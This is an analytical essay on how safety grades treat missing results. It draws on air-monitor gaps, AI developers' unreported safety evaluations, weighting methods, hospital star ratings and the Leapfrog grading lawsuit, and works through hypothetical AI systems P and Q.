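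In September 2013, lane closures near the George Washington Bridge caused days of traffic jams in New Jersey. A monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, set out to test whether the monitor had a habit of stopping at convenient times. (The Rubin here is Edward Rubin, an economist.)

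Mu and colleagues needed a record of what officials expected, so they used public air quality alerts, which local agencies issue based on their own forecasts. The firehouse monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert. The drop was largest on the day of the alert and the day before, at almost 29 points. To check whether this could be chance, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a change as large.

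They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 12% showed an unusual change around alerts, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance, and the excess came from monitors that recorded less. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. In and around Phoenix, for example, 23 of 86 looked suspicious. Such monitors were also more common in counties that were failing the federal limits, which had more to gain from missing a bad day.

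EPA officials who were shown the findings by Mu and colleagues suggested an innocent explanation: local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to get them ready for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors missed the peaks. I find their reply only partly convincing as evidence about intent, since monitors would also miss the peaks if the maintenance were badly timed.

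The clustering and the link with failing counties are harder to explain by maintenance. Mu and colleagues point out that the readings understate pollution whether or not maintenance was the cause, because the days the monitors missed were dirtier than the days they recorded.

To find out how polluted the missing days were, the researchers used other monitors within 20 miles to estimate the missing fine-particle readings, which was possible for 39% of the gaps. At the suspicious monitors, the missing days included more very polluted days than the recorded days did. At the other monitors, missing and recorded days were similar. The EPA's practice of ignoring gaps was therefore wrong for the suspicious monitors, but assuming the worst about every gap would have been wrong for most monitors.

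Gaps in measurement can mislead even when they follow a fixed schedule. Some air monitors run only once every six days, regardless of weather or traffic. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days, because polluters could predict the schedule and cut back on monitored days. A developer who knows which hazards a grade omits could neglect them in the same way.

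### What AI developers leave unreported

For AI, the evidence consists mostly of counts of what developers have published. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent AI agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. (An earlier count, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), was 198.)

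The blanks cluster in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other software. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of all other fields. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results.

Leon Staufer, the lead author, told the university that developers are much more forthcoming about capabilities than about safety, and called this "a weaker form of safety washing". The gap is not huge, since nine of the agents have published capability benchmarks and five have published internal safety results. Most of these developers have published neither.

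Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares seven large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only 5 of the 63 for responsible AI. Stanford HAI cautions against concluding that the companies ignore safety, because they run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a comparable form. A blank in its table could therefore mean that a developer ran no test, ran a different one or withheld the result.

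Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, come closest to explaining why some hazards are not measured. They scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Scores ranged from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

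Some gaps are attributed to a lack of methods. Only 8% of the release reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders can't easily fill that gap without information from the developer. Developers used to report environmental impacts, but the average score for this reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The mix of developers changed in between, but reporting also declined within individual companies. A lack of methods can't explain that decline, because those companies had already measured the impacts they stopped reporting.

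One interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Interviewees disagreed about the reason for the gap on bias. One said that no evaluations exist for it, while another said that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Reuel and colleagues found many outside studies of bias, which suggests that it can be tested, although a general test may be a poor guide to bias in a particular product.

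These interviews are direct evidence that motive matters, but ten anonymous people can't tell us why a particular company left a particular field blank, and neither can the counts. Mu and colleagues could go further because they had years of daily readings, a record of what officials expected and nearby monitors to compare with. An AI grader usually has none of these, only one blank per hazard. The best substitutes are a developer's earlier reports and results from outside testers.

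### Assigning a reason to each gap

A grader can work through each gap in the following order.

1. Check whether the hazard applies. Accept "not applicable" only with a reason that an outsider could verify, such as that the product doesn't accept images.
2. Look for results from comparable systems. If another system has a valid result for the hazard, a lack of tests isn't the reason.
3. Ask the developer and the testers in writing whether anyone ran the test, and set a deadline. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents, so many questions will go unanswered. They recorded "none found" separately from "none", which they used only for confirmed absence. A grader should do the same.
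4. If nobody ran the test, find out who dropped it and when. A test plan that predates all the results supports an explanation of time or cost. A decision made after a pilot test does not.
5. Compare the answer with the developer's earlier reports and with outside tests. A company that used to publish the result and then stopped should have to explain why.
6. Record the reason and the evidence for it. Without evidence, write "unknown", and don't assume that the missing score resembles the published ones.

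System Q has results for both cyber misuse and manipulation, so tests for them exist. If P is a general-purpose chatbot, both hazards also apply to it, and the remaining possible reasons for its missing results are cost, time, refused access and a withheld result. The table doesn't show which of these explains either gap, so the grader should record the reason for both as unknown.

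## Choosing weights, and what happens when an unmeasured category is left out

Even if nobody can say why System P has no results for cyber misuse and manipulation, its graders have to publish something. The easiest option is to average the four scores they have and ignore the two gaps. This has exactly the same effect on the grade as giving P a high score for both hazards, although it looks neutral.

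### The score hidden in a gap

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average. Each category has a weight w and a score s, the weights add up to 1, and the overall score is the sum of every w × s. If some categories have no score, graders can add up w × s for the others and divide by the total weight of those others, which rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 again. Call that total weight W and the resulting average A. For the measured categories, then:

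sum of w × s = W × A

Now suppose the graders keep every category and enter the score A in each gap. The gaps have a total weight of 1 − W, so the overall score is:

W × A + (1 − W) × A = A

Leaving an unmeasured category out gives the same grade as assuming the system would have scored its average on the measured categories there, whatever the weights and scores.

P's overall score is (96 + 92 + 88 + 94) ÷ 4 = 92.5, an A. Q's is (90 + 88 + 86 + 90 + 78 + 72) ÷ 6 = 84.0, a B. Leaving out P's unmeasured categories, cyber misuse and manipulation, gives it the same overall score as if it had scored 92.5 on both, while Q scored 78 and 72 on them.

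P may still deserve to rank above Q. Its four scores total 370 and Q's six total 504, so P needs 134 more points to match Q. That is an average of 67 on its two unmeasured categories, lower than either of Q's scores for those hazards. P's letter grade is much less secure than its rank, because an A over all six categories takes 540 points and P would need to average 85 on the missing two.

The algebra also shows that a developer can raise its average by withholding any score that is below the average of the rest. If Q's developer withheld the 72 for manipulation, Q's average would rise from 84.0 to 86.4. Withholding the 78 for cyber misuse as well would raise it to 88.5. If the developer published only the results for self-harm and weapons, Q would average 90 and get an A, with coverage of 33%.

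### Every grade has weights, including zeros

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that giving every category equal weight is still a choice of weights. Equal weighting can also hide the lack of a good basis for choosing any other weights. And when categories have equal weights, groups of categories usually don't. For instance, AILuminate uses the same number of prompts for each category, so its five physical hazards together have two and a half times the weight of its two contextual ones.

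A hazard missing from the taxonomy has a weight of zero, so P would get the same 92.5 if its graders deleted cyber misuse and manipulation from their list.

A buyer can't correct for the gaps by giving the missing hazards more weight. Suppose a buyer puts 30% on cyber misuse, 30% on manipulation and 10% on each of the other four categories. Q's score falls to 80.4 because its two weakest results now count for more. P has no results for those two hazards, so its four measured categories are rescaled from 10% to 25% each, the same as before, and its score stays at 92.5. Shifting more weight to the two hazards would lower Q's score further without changing P's.

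The choice of weights can change rankings a lot even when no scores are missing. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on technological achievement using five weighting methods. South Korea comes second under one and sixth under another, and Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. One method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score, within limits, and Finland, Sweden and the United States tie for first place with perfect scores. A safety grade that leaves out whatever a developer withholds works similarly but without the limits, because the developer can reduce an embarrassing category's weight to zero by withholding the result.

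Graders might also give less weight to hazards with poor evidence, such as one tested with 24 prompts instead of 1,000. This is sensible if the aim is a statistically stable grade, but the handbook warns that weighting by data quality can favour whatever is easy to measure. Some of the most severe AI hazards are hard to test, so readers could learn little about them from a very stable grade.

### Weighting by how often people ask

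Yu and colleagues propose taking account of how people really use chatbots. A raw refusal rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common, although some are more than a hundred times as common as others. They multiply the failure rate in each category by its prevalence, meaning the share of real requests that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

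The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench and the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. The table gives these figures per million requests and adds a recalculation.

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Failures per million, as printed | Failures per million, recalculated |
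|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 1,200 | 9,010 |

Two of the printed products don't match their inputs. The one for violence can't be right because it implies that the model failed on more requests than it received. Recalculating them reverses the order of the two largest categories and gives about six times as many failures on sexual content as on violence. Yu and colleagues also describe sexual content as the larger category in their appendix, although their main text repeats the wrong figure for violence. Their general point still holds, since refusal rates that all lie between 80% and 98% correspond to exposure figures that differ by a factor of about 800.

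These figures would be alarming as weights for a safety grade, though. Among the four categories, sexual content would get 85% of the weight and self-harm less than 1%. If the model stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, the total number of failures would rise by less than 5%.

Yu and colleagues accept that a rare catastrophe can matter more than a common nuisance, and they suggest multiplying by severity as well. They test this on conversations in which American teenagers ask chatbots for mental-health support. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, they estimate that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol carries about 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models fell below the standard for a good response at the same rate, 12.5%. The estimate assumes that OpenAI reaches 59% of users and Anthropic 3%, and this twentyfold difference more than accounts for the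 result. A regulator could use the figure to decide which company to inspect first, but it is less useful to a parent choosing between the two chatbots because it mostly reflects their popularity.

Graders can estimate how often people make a kind of request even if nobody has tested how a system responds to it. They could then report that an untested hazard comes up in, say, one request in twenty. This would give readers some idea of how much the gap matters in ordinary use, though they still wouldn't know the failure rate.

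### How much disagreement comes from weights

Some evidence on how much weights matter in practice comes from ESG ratings, which grade companies for investors on environmental, social and governance issues. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

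The agencies used 709 indicators between them, and no two agencies organised theirs in the same way. The researchers sorted the indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to work out what weights each agency must have been using. The weights they inferred reproduced the original ratings well enough, with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, to split the disagreement into three parts:

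- Measurement, 56%: agencies measure the same thing differently. For example, one judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope, 38%: an agency includes something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Weights, 6%: agencies give different importance to the same thing.

Leaving a category out of a rating is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Differences in which categories were included caused about six times as much disagreement among the six ratings as differences in the weights of shared categories. Only ten of the 64 categories appeared in all six ratings, and some ratings omitted even taxes.

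The 6% share for weights probably understates their importance in safety grades. ESG agencies spread their weights over dozens of categories, so any one weight has little effect on the result. A grade with six or twelve categories is more sensitive to its weights, and the rankings behind the MIT nutrition label did change with them. The larger shares for measurement and scope are more plausible for AI, because two tests of prompt injection can produce 0% and 100% for the same model.

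Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect: an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others too. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which company and which category the agency was rating. Rescaling the weights to make up for an unmeasured category builds the same tendency into the formula, since it treats good results on the measured hazards as evidence of equally good results on the unmeasured ones.

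### When good scores can make up for bad ones

In an average, a good result in one category can offset a bad one in another, which is called compensation. If P's missing score for cyber misuse turned out to be 35, a 99 for manipulation would still give it an overall score of 84.0, the same as Q's, and a B. Whether that's acceptable depends on the hazards. A buyer might accept a slightly lower score on hate for a slightly higher one on privacy, but probably wouldn't accept a system that helps with cyber-attacks in return for excellent privacy.

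Changing the weights doesn't stop good scores in some categories from offsetting a bad score in another. The OECD explains that the weights in an average are rates of exchange, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. If a buyer puts 30% on cyber misuse and 10% on privacy, one point on cyber misuse is worth three on privacy. With more weight on cyber misuse, offsetting a bad score there takes more points elsewhere, but enough good scores can still offset it unless the other weights are very small.

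Graders who want high scores to offset low ones less can use a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. The handbook's example has one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives the unbalanced country more reason to raise its low scores. If each country improves one of its lowest scores by one point, the unbalanced country's geometric mean rises by 19% and the balanced country's by 4%.

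A stricter alternative is to report only the worst category's score, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for it. The table applies all three rules to P and Q. The last column shows the results if P's developer published a score of 35 for cyber misuse and the graders still left manipulation out.

| Rule | P, both gaps left out | Q, all six results | P with a published 35 for cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
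| Arithmetic mean | 92.5 (A) | 84.0 (B) | 81.0 (B) |
| Geometric mean | 92.5 (A) | 83.7 (B) | 76.1 (C) |
| Worst category | 88 (B) | 72 (C) | 35 (F) |

P ranks above Q under every rule as long as P's developer publishes nothing more. Omitting an unmeasured category from the geometric mean is equivalent to giving it the geometric mean of the measured scores, just as omitting it from the arithmetic mean is equivalent to giving it their average. Under the worst-category rule, omitting it is equivalent to giving it a score of at least 88.

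Stricter rules also give a developer more reason to hide a bad result. Withholding the 35 raises P's grade by 11.5 points under the arithmetic mean, about 16 under the geometric mean and 53 under the worst-category rule. Publishing a result that is better than its others can raise a developer's average, but under the worst-category rule another result can only lower the grade or leave it unchanged. A grader who adopts that rule to be tough on dangerous systems, without also deciding how to treat missing results, therefore gives every developer a reason to publish as little as possible.

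The handbook describes one more approach, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. It compares two systems category by category and ranks first the one that wins most categories. P beats Q on four of the six, so the two unmeasured categories, cyber misuse and manipulation, can't change the ranking. Unfortunately, this is because the method ignores the size of each difference, so P would still win if it scored zero on both.

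### Hospital stars and the safety cap

Graders of American hospitals have dealt with both compensation and missing results on a large scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, rates each hospital from one to five stars. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the method. CMS puts its measures on a common scale, averages them within five groups and combines the group scores using fixed weights. If a hospital treated too few patients to have enough results in one group, CMS can redistribute that group's weight proportionally among the other groups.

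| Measure group | Standard weight | Weight when Safety of Care is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 28.2% |
| Safety of Care | 22% | None |
| Readmission | 22% | 28.2% |
| Patient Experience | 22% | 28.2% |
| Timely and Effective Care | 12% | 15.4% |

This is the same rescaling as for P. It has the same effect as giving a hospital with no measured safety score a safety score equal to its own weighted average on the other four groups.

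CMS limits the effect of missing categories in two ways. First, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups to get a rating, and one of those groups has to be Mortality or Safety of Care. A hospital that qualifies through Mortality can therefore be rated without any safety results. Second, CMS compares hospitals only with others that have enough measures in the same number of groups, and an algorithm sorts each set of peers into five clusters, one for each number of stars.

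Compensation caused a more visible problem, because some hospitals earned five stars despite safety scores in the lowest quarter. CMS responded by capping hospitals in that quarter at four stars in 2026. From 2027, any such hospital will lose a star unless it has only one. According to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), the cap affected 15 of the 3,203 rated hospitals. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reported that, on 2024 data, CMS estimated the 2027 rule would have lowered the ratings of 459 of 2,847 hospitals, compared with 14 for the cap.

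Both penalties apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures. In 2026, all 2,277 hospitals with enough data in five groups met that condition, but only 48 of the 749 with four groups did, and only 34 of the 177 with three. The other 844 rated hospitals, about a quarter of the total, are exempt from the cap, though some may have one or two safety measures. Among the hospitals with four groups, 86 received five stars. At most 48 of those could have had three safety measures, so at least 38 five-star hospitals were exempt from the cap, more than twice as many as it affected.

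These hospitals aren't necessarily unsafe, and they mostly didn't exempt themselves. According to CMS, hospitals generally can't choose which measures to collect data for, and CMS leaves out measures with too few cases because the results would be unreliable. The gaps are largely due to hospital size. Only 7% of the hospitals with four groups have 100 beds or more, compared with 78% of those with five. Critical Access Hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, have more choice. They take part voluntarily and can ask CMS not to publish their rating after seeing it in advance.

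AI developers are more like the Critical Access Hospitals, since they can often see a result before deciding whether to release it. If an AI grader copied the CMS cap without making reporting compulsory, any developer with poor results on a severe hazard could avoid the penalty by withholding them.

### Air quality indices report the worst pollutant monitored

The US Air Quality Index uses the worst-category rule. The EPA calculates a value for each measured pollutant on a common scale, where 0 to 50 is good, 51 to 100 is moderate, 101 to 150 is unhealthy for sensitive groups and anything above 300 is hazardous. The highest value becomes the index for the day.

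Suppose a town has values of 140 for fine particles, 60 for ozone and 20 for carbon monoxide. The average is 73, which would count as moderate, but the index uses the highest value, 140, so people with asthma get a warning. Using the highest value makes sense for air because low carbon monoxide doesn't protect anyone from particles. The federal reporting rule, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, also requires each report to name the pollutant with the highest value. Readers can then see which pollutant determined the index, information that an average would hide.

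The rule works only if there is a reading for the pollutant that matters. If the town's particle monitor stops working, the highest remaining value is 60 and the day is rated moderate. Ozone is then listed as the main pollutant, with no sign that the particle reading is missing. The Jersey City monitor that stopped recording around pollution alerts measured this same kind of particle. An equal-weight average would also have fallen, from 73 to 40, but the index falls more than twice as far. Because a single bad reading can set off a warning, the index is very sensitive to losing that reading.

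### Red lines for children's chatbots

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes an AI rating designed to limit how much good results can offset bad ones. The organisation advises families on media and technology. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tests AI products that children use and rates each against eight principles, such as fairness and responsible use of data, on a five-level scale of risk from Minimal to Unacceptable. It doesn't average these ratings to get the overall one, because good results on some principles could then cancel out failures that put a child's life at risk.

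Instead, its researchers judge how likely each documented harm is and how serious it would be. A severe harm is rated High risk even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it is any more likely. A negligible harm is never rated above Low. A severe harm that occurs often enough to matter determines the overall rating, however well the product does elsewhere.

The institute sets stricter standards for five "Red Line" categories:

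- suicide and self-harm
- sexual exploitation of minors, including grooming
- access to dangerous substances
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality
- disordered eating

For example, a product currently has to recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a young user is in crisis.

A red line alone wouldn't help Q against P. If graders capped a system at a C for any category score below 75, Q's 72 for manipulation would lower its grade from a B to a C, and P would keep its A. Common Sense Media partly addresses this problem by running the tests itself. It asks companies for information but finishes the assessment whether or not they reply, so a company can't remove a hazard from the rating by refusing to cooperate.

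The institute chooses which Red Lines to test according to a product's purpose, features and context, so there can still be gaps. An untested Red Line can't lower a rating, and two products with the same rating may have had different tests. Common Sense Media also bases its ratings on its researchers' judgement, with no fixed formula, so an outsider can't recalculate a rating to include a missing hazard. Some of the institute's money comes from makers of the products it assesses, although it says it keeps full editorial control.

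### The case for leaving gaps out

The best defence of leaving gaps out is that it's honest, because graders report only what they tested. If they entered a low number for P's cyber misuse, they would be accusing its developer of a failure that nobody had observed, and a high number would be undeserved praise. Medicare makes a similarly limited claim on its page for patients, *Overall star rating for hospitals*, where more stars mean better performance on "the available quality measures". It also warns there that some new or small hospitals may not report data on everything.

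Someone who defends leaving out an unmeasured category could accept that this gives the same grade as assigning it the average of the measured categories, but deny that this matters. Suppose a nurse measures twenty of the thirty people in a room and reports that those twenty average 170 cm. She would get the same figure for all thirty by assuming that the other ten also average 170 cm, but she hasn't assumed anything about them. On this view, someone can likewise grade the measured categories without assuming anything about the unmeasured one.

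Averaging only the measured hazards is sound as long as the score is reported as covering only those hazards. "P averaged 92.5 on self-harm, privacy, hate and weapons" is true and assumes nothing about the other two hazards. But calling 92.5 P's overall score, or comparing it with Q's 84.0, which covers all six hazards, makes sense only if P's four results are representative of all six.

Graders could compare the two systems fairly by using only the four categories measured for both. P would then lead by 92.5 to 88.5, without any assumption about its missing scores. But graders would have to discard Q's scores of 78 and 72, which are the lowest in the table and the only evidence anyone has about those two hazards.

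Q's results also show how far off the hidden guess might be. If testers had skipped the same two categories for Q, rescaling would have filled both gaps with 88.5. Q's actual scores there average 75, so the guess would have been 13.5 points too high. This can happen even if no one concealed anything, because some hazards are harder for a system to handle than others. The OECD similarly warns that dropping whole records, such as countries, from a data set gives unbiased results only if the dropped records are a random sample of all the records.

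The handbook also quotes the statisticians Donald Rubin and Arthur Dempster, who called the idea of filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous", partly because it can lull people into believing that the data are complete. Leaving a category out carries the same danger, which is harder to spot because there is no filled-in number to question.

Graders can reasonably leave a category out if the hazard doesn't apply to a system, or if they tested no system on it and the grade's title names the hazards they did test. P's graders could truthfully publish "A for self-harm, privacy, hate and weapons". If they shorten that to "A" on a scale meant for six hazards, they should be ready to explain why they expect P to average at least 85 on the two untested ones.

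## Counting an unmeasured category as a failure

If P's graders enter zero for both of its unmeasured categories instead of leaving them out, its overall score drops from 92.5 to 61.7 (370 ÷ 6). P goes from an A to a D, and from 8.5 points above Q to about 22 below it, although nobody has learned anything new about either system. Since zero is the worst possible result, 61.7 is the lowest average P could have.

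The rule changes what developers gain by staying silent. The table compares it with leaving gaps out.

| What the developer does | Gaps left out | Gaps counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| P's developer publishes nothing more | 92.5 (A) | 61.7 (D) |
| P's developer publishes a 35 for cyber misuse | 81.0 (B) | 67.5 (D) |
| Q's developer publishes all six results | 84.0 (B) | 84.0 (B) |
| Q's developer withholds the 72 for manipulation | 86.4 (B) | 72.0 (C) |

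Both developers do better by hiding a bad result when graders leave gaps out, but if gaps count as zero, publishing any result above zero raises the grade. Weights also start to matter for P. A buyer who puts 30% on each of cyber misuse and manipulation, and 10% on each of the other categories, would give P 37 when gaps count as zero, instead of 92.5.

Counting gaps as zero has a more drastic effect under stricter ways of combining scores. With the geometric mean or the worst-category rule, a single gap makes the overall score zero, so P fails, as does every other system without a complete set of results.

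### The case for zeros

People who favour this rule argue that the developer should have to show that its system is safe, because it is the one claiming so. The developer can also test the system or let someone else do it, while a parent or a school usually can't. If nobody knows whether a system helps with cyber-attacks, they would therefore fail it in that category. Drug regulators work in roughly this way, since a company has to test a medicine for side effects before it can be approved.

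Supporters of scoring untested hazards as zero also argue that it makes developers test more. An untested hazard gets the worst possible score, so even a mediocre result would improve a developer's grade. And if readers should assume the worst about a developer that reports no result, as the economists' disclosure argument suggests, a zero builds that assumption into the grade.

Scoring unmeasured categories as zero encourages developers to test, but it rewards any test, including a poor one. P's developer could run 24 easy prompts on manipulation, score 95 and raise P's overall score by almost 16 points, even though manipulation would still be undertested. Graders who use zeros therefore need to set a minimum standard for tests and give a zero to any category whose test doesn't meet it.

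Zeros also make it harder for graders to add hazards to their list. Suppose P and Q's graders add loss of control as a seventh category before anyone has a test for it. P falls to 52.9, an F. Q falls from 84.0 to 72.0, a C, even though its developer published everything anyone had asked for. Developers would have good reason to lobby for a short list of hazards.

Scoring an unmeasured category as zero assumes the worst possible result. On AILuminate, this would mean counting all 1,000 responses in an untested category as violations. A system that responded safely to all the other 11,000 prompts would still have a violation rate of 8.3%. If the reference system's rate is 2%, as in the earlier illustration, that is more than four times the reference rate, and the system would be graded Poor. All but one of the systems in the published English results received a better overall grade.

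### When a zero is a measurement

Whether a zero is right depends on what the grade claims to measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, such as whether they publish a model's size and what kinds of input it accepts. If a company doesn't publish its model's size, zero is the correct score for that indicator, because it measures only whether the information is public, and the scorers looked and found that it isn't.

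In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged 41, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models. These zeros reflect missing disclosure, such as Google not reporting the size of its models. A low total score likewise does not show that a company's models are more dangerous, though it does mean that outsiders have less to check.

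The Index also treats withholding information from the public differently from withholding it from the graders. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. For six of the companies it scored, including Anthropic and Mistral, the team gathered public information itself, with help from an AI agent. A company that refused to cooperate could still rank well, as Anthropic did in 2025, when it came second among the six companies scored in all three editions.

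SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well AI companies manage risk based on what they have published, so a practice for which it finds no public evidence earns no credit. Anthropic had the highest score in the 2025 ratings, at 35%. These scores measure published commitments, and SaferAI can fairly reply to complaints that outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made in public. Using the scores to judge what happens inside a company assumes that unpublished practices don't exist, though some companies may do more than they write down. A grade for a whole company, such as the AI Safety Index, can combine measured zeros and assumed zeros in a single letter.

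The graders could truthfully publish a zero for P on "disclosure of cyber misuse results", but they have no evidence for a zero on "safety against cyber misuse", which would be a claim about how P behaves. An American nonprofit that grades hospitals has spent 2026 in court over almost exactly this difference.

### Leapfrog's low scores for hospitals that declined its survey

The Leapfrog Group, which employers and other large buyers of health care founded in 2000, gives hospitals a Safety Grade from A to F twice a year. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) described how Leapfrog calculates the grade in a ruling after a five-day trial. Half of the grade comes from ten measures of harm to patients, such as infections, and half from twelve measures of safe practices, such as whether doctors enter prescriptions by computer. Some of the data come from the federal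 Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and the rest from Leapfrog's own voluntary survey.

When a hospital declined the survey, Leapfrog could fill five of the gaps on patient harm with CMS data. It left out three measures of leadership and nursing and gave their weight to other measures of safe practice. That left four measures, for which it assigned a score:

- computerised prescribing
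- bar codes for checking medicines before a patient gets them
- specialist doctors in intensive care
- hand hygiene

Until 2024, when a hospital did not answer Leapfrog's survey, Leapfrog used the hospital's most recent score on each of four measures. If the hospital had no recent score, Leapfrog assigned a low score for intensive care and the average of similar hospitals for the other three measures. Leapfrog came to see the average as an undeserved benefit, since a hospital with poor hand hygiene could get a typical score by not answering. From fall 2024, a hospital without a recent score got the lowest score of any participating hospital on each measure. These scores were 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100, for a total of 60 out of 400, and no participating hospital had scored that low on all four.

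The assigned low scores also carried more weight than real scores did. The four measures make up 24% of a participating hospital's grade, but they made up 31% of a non-participant's because Leapfrog left out the three leadership and nursing measures and rescaled the rest. Participating hospitals averaged 362 out of 400 on the four measures in spring 2025. If Leapfrog simply averaged scores from 0 to 100, with the four measures weighted equally, the assigned scores would put a non-participant about 23 points behind a typical participant, including about five points from the rescaling. Leapfrog's actual scale is different, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how leaving out some missing measures can increase the penalty for others.

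Five Tenet Healthcare hospitals in and around Palm Beach, Florida, stopped answering the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their grades fell when the rule changed.

| Round | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, before the change | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fall 2024 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Fall 2025 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The hospitals sued in April 2025 under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. They later dropped their claim for money and asked only for an order to stop the grades.

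### The March 2026 ruling

On March 6, 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog's method was unfair and deceptive. He accepted that filling in missing data can be sound, but not the way Leapfrog did it.

Much of the judge's reasoning concerned whether the low scores were likely to be accurate. When the five hospitals last took part, in 2021, they had scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. Leapfrog had done no analysis to show that hospitals that decline the survey perform worse on these measures. It argued that hospitals skip the survey to hide bad results, and one employee had written in an internal message that Leapfrog had to assume this at some point. The judge found it more convincing that hospitals decline because the survey takes a lot of work, which Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated at two weeks of staff time.

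The 2021 scores are the only direct evidence about these hospitals on these measures, and they are far from 60. They were three years old by the time of the change, though, and hospitals can get worse. Leapfrog's one real reason for its assumption was the general argument about silence, and it had no data to show how far that argument applied to hospitals.

The judge also relied on Leapfrog's internal correspondence. Patrick Romano, a member of its expert panel, called the change a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and advised Leapfrog to impose any penalty openly. In 2013, the panel had promised in its published method not to penalize hospitals for missing data. The unfairness finding rests mainly on this evidence that Leapfrog was using bad grades to pressure hospitals to take part in the survey.

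The judge based the finding of deception on how Leapfrog presented the grades. Leapfrog told readers that the grade reflected how well a hospital does on safety, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey." It also described its method as peer-reviewed, which the judge found untrue. A footnote explained that Leapfrog had assigned a score because the hospital declined to report, but the hospitals' marketing expert testified that reaching the footnote took 23 clicks. About 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained the method.

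The judge gives two answers on whether a zero would have been acceptable. He first reasons that a zero would at least have shown that the hospital hadn't taken part, whereas scores like 5 and 15 look like the results of an assessment. A page later, he concludes that even a zero would mislead, because readers would think the hospital had done far worse than its peers. The second answer is more persuasive for a letter grade, since readers never see the zero used to calculate it.

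A wrongly low score can also hurt patients. Hospital executives described a man with an open finger fracture who left West Boca Medical Center against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade, although the hospital has a hand surgery unit. At St. Mary's Medical Center, the share of patients who said they would choose it fell from 78% to 55% in under a year. As witnesses, the executives had an obvious interest in the outcome, and other things can drive patients away. But West Boca's walk-in emergency visits fell by about 15%, while its ambulance arrivals, where patients don't choose the hospital, fell by only 3%, as one would expect if the grade had deterred patients.

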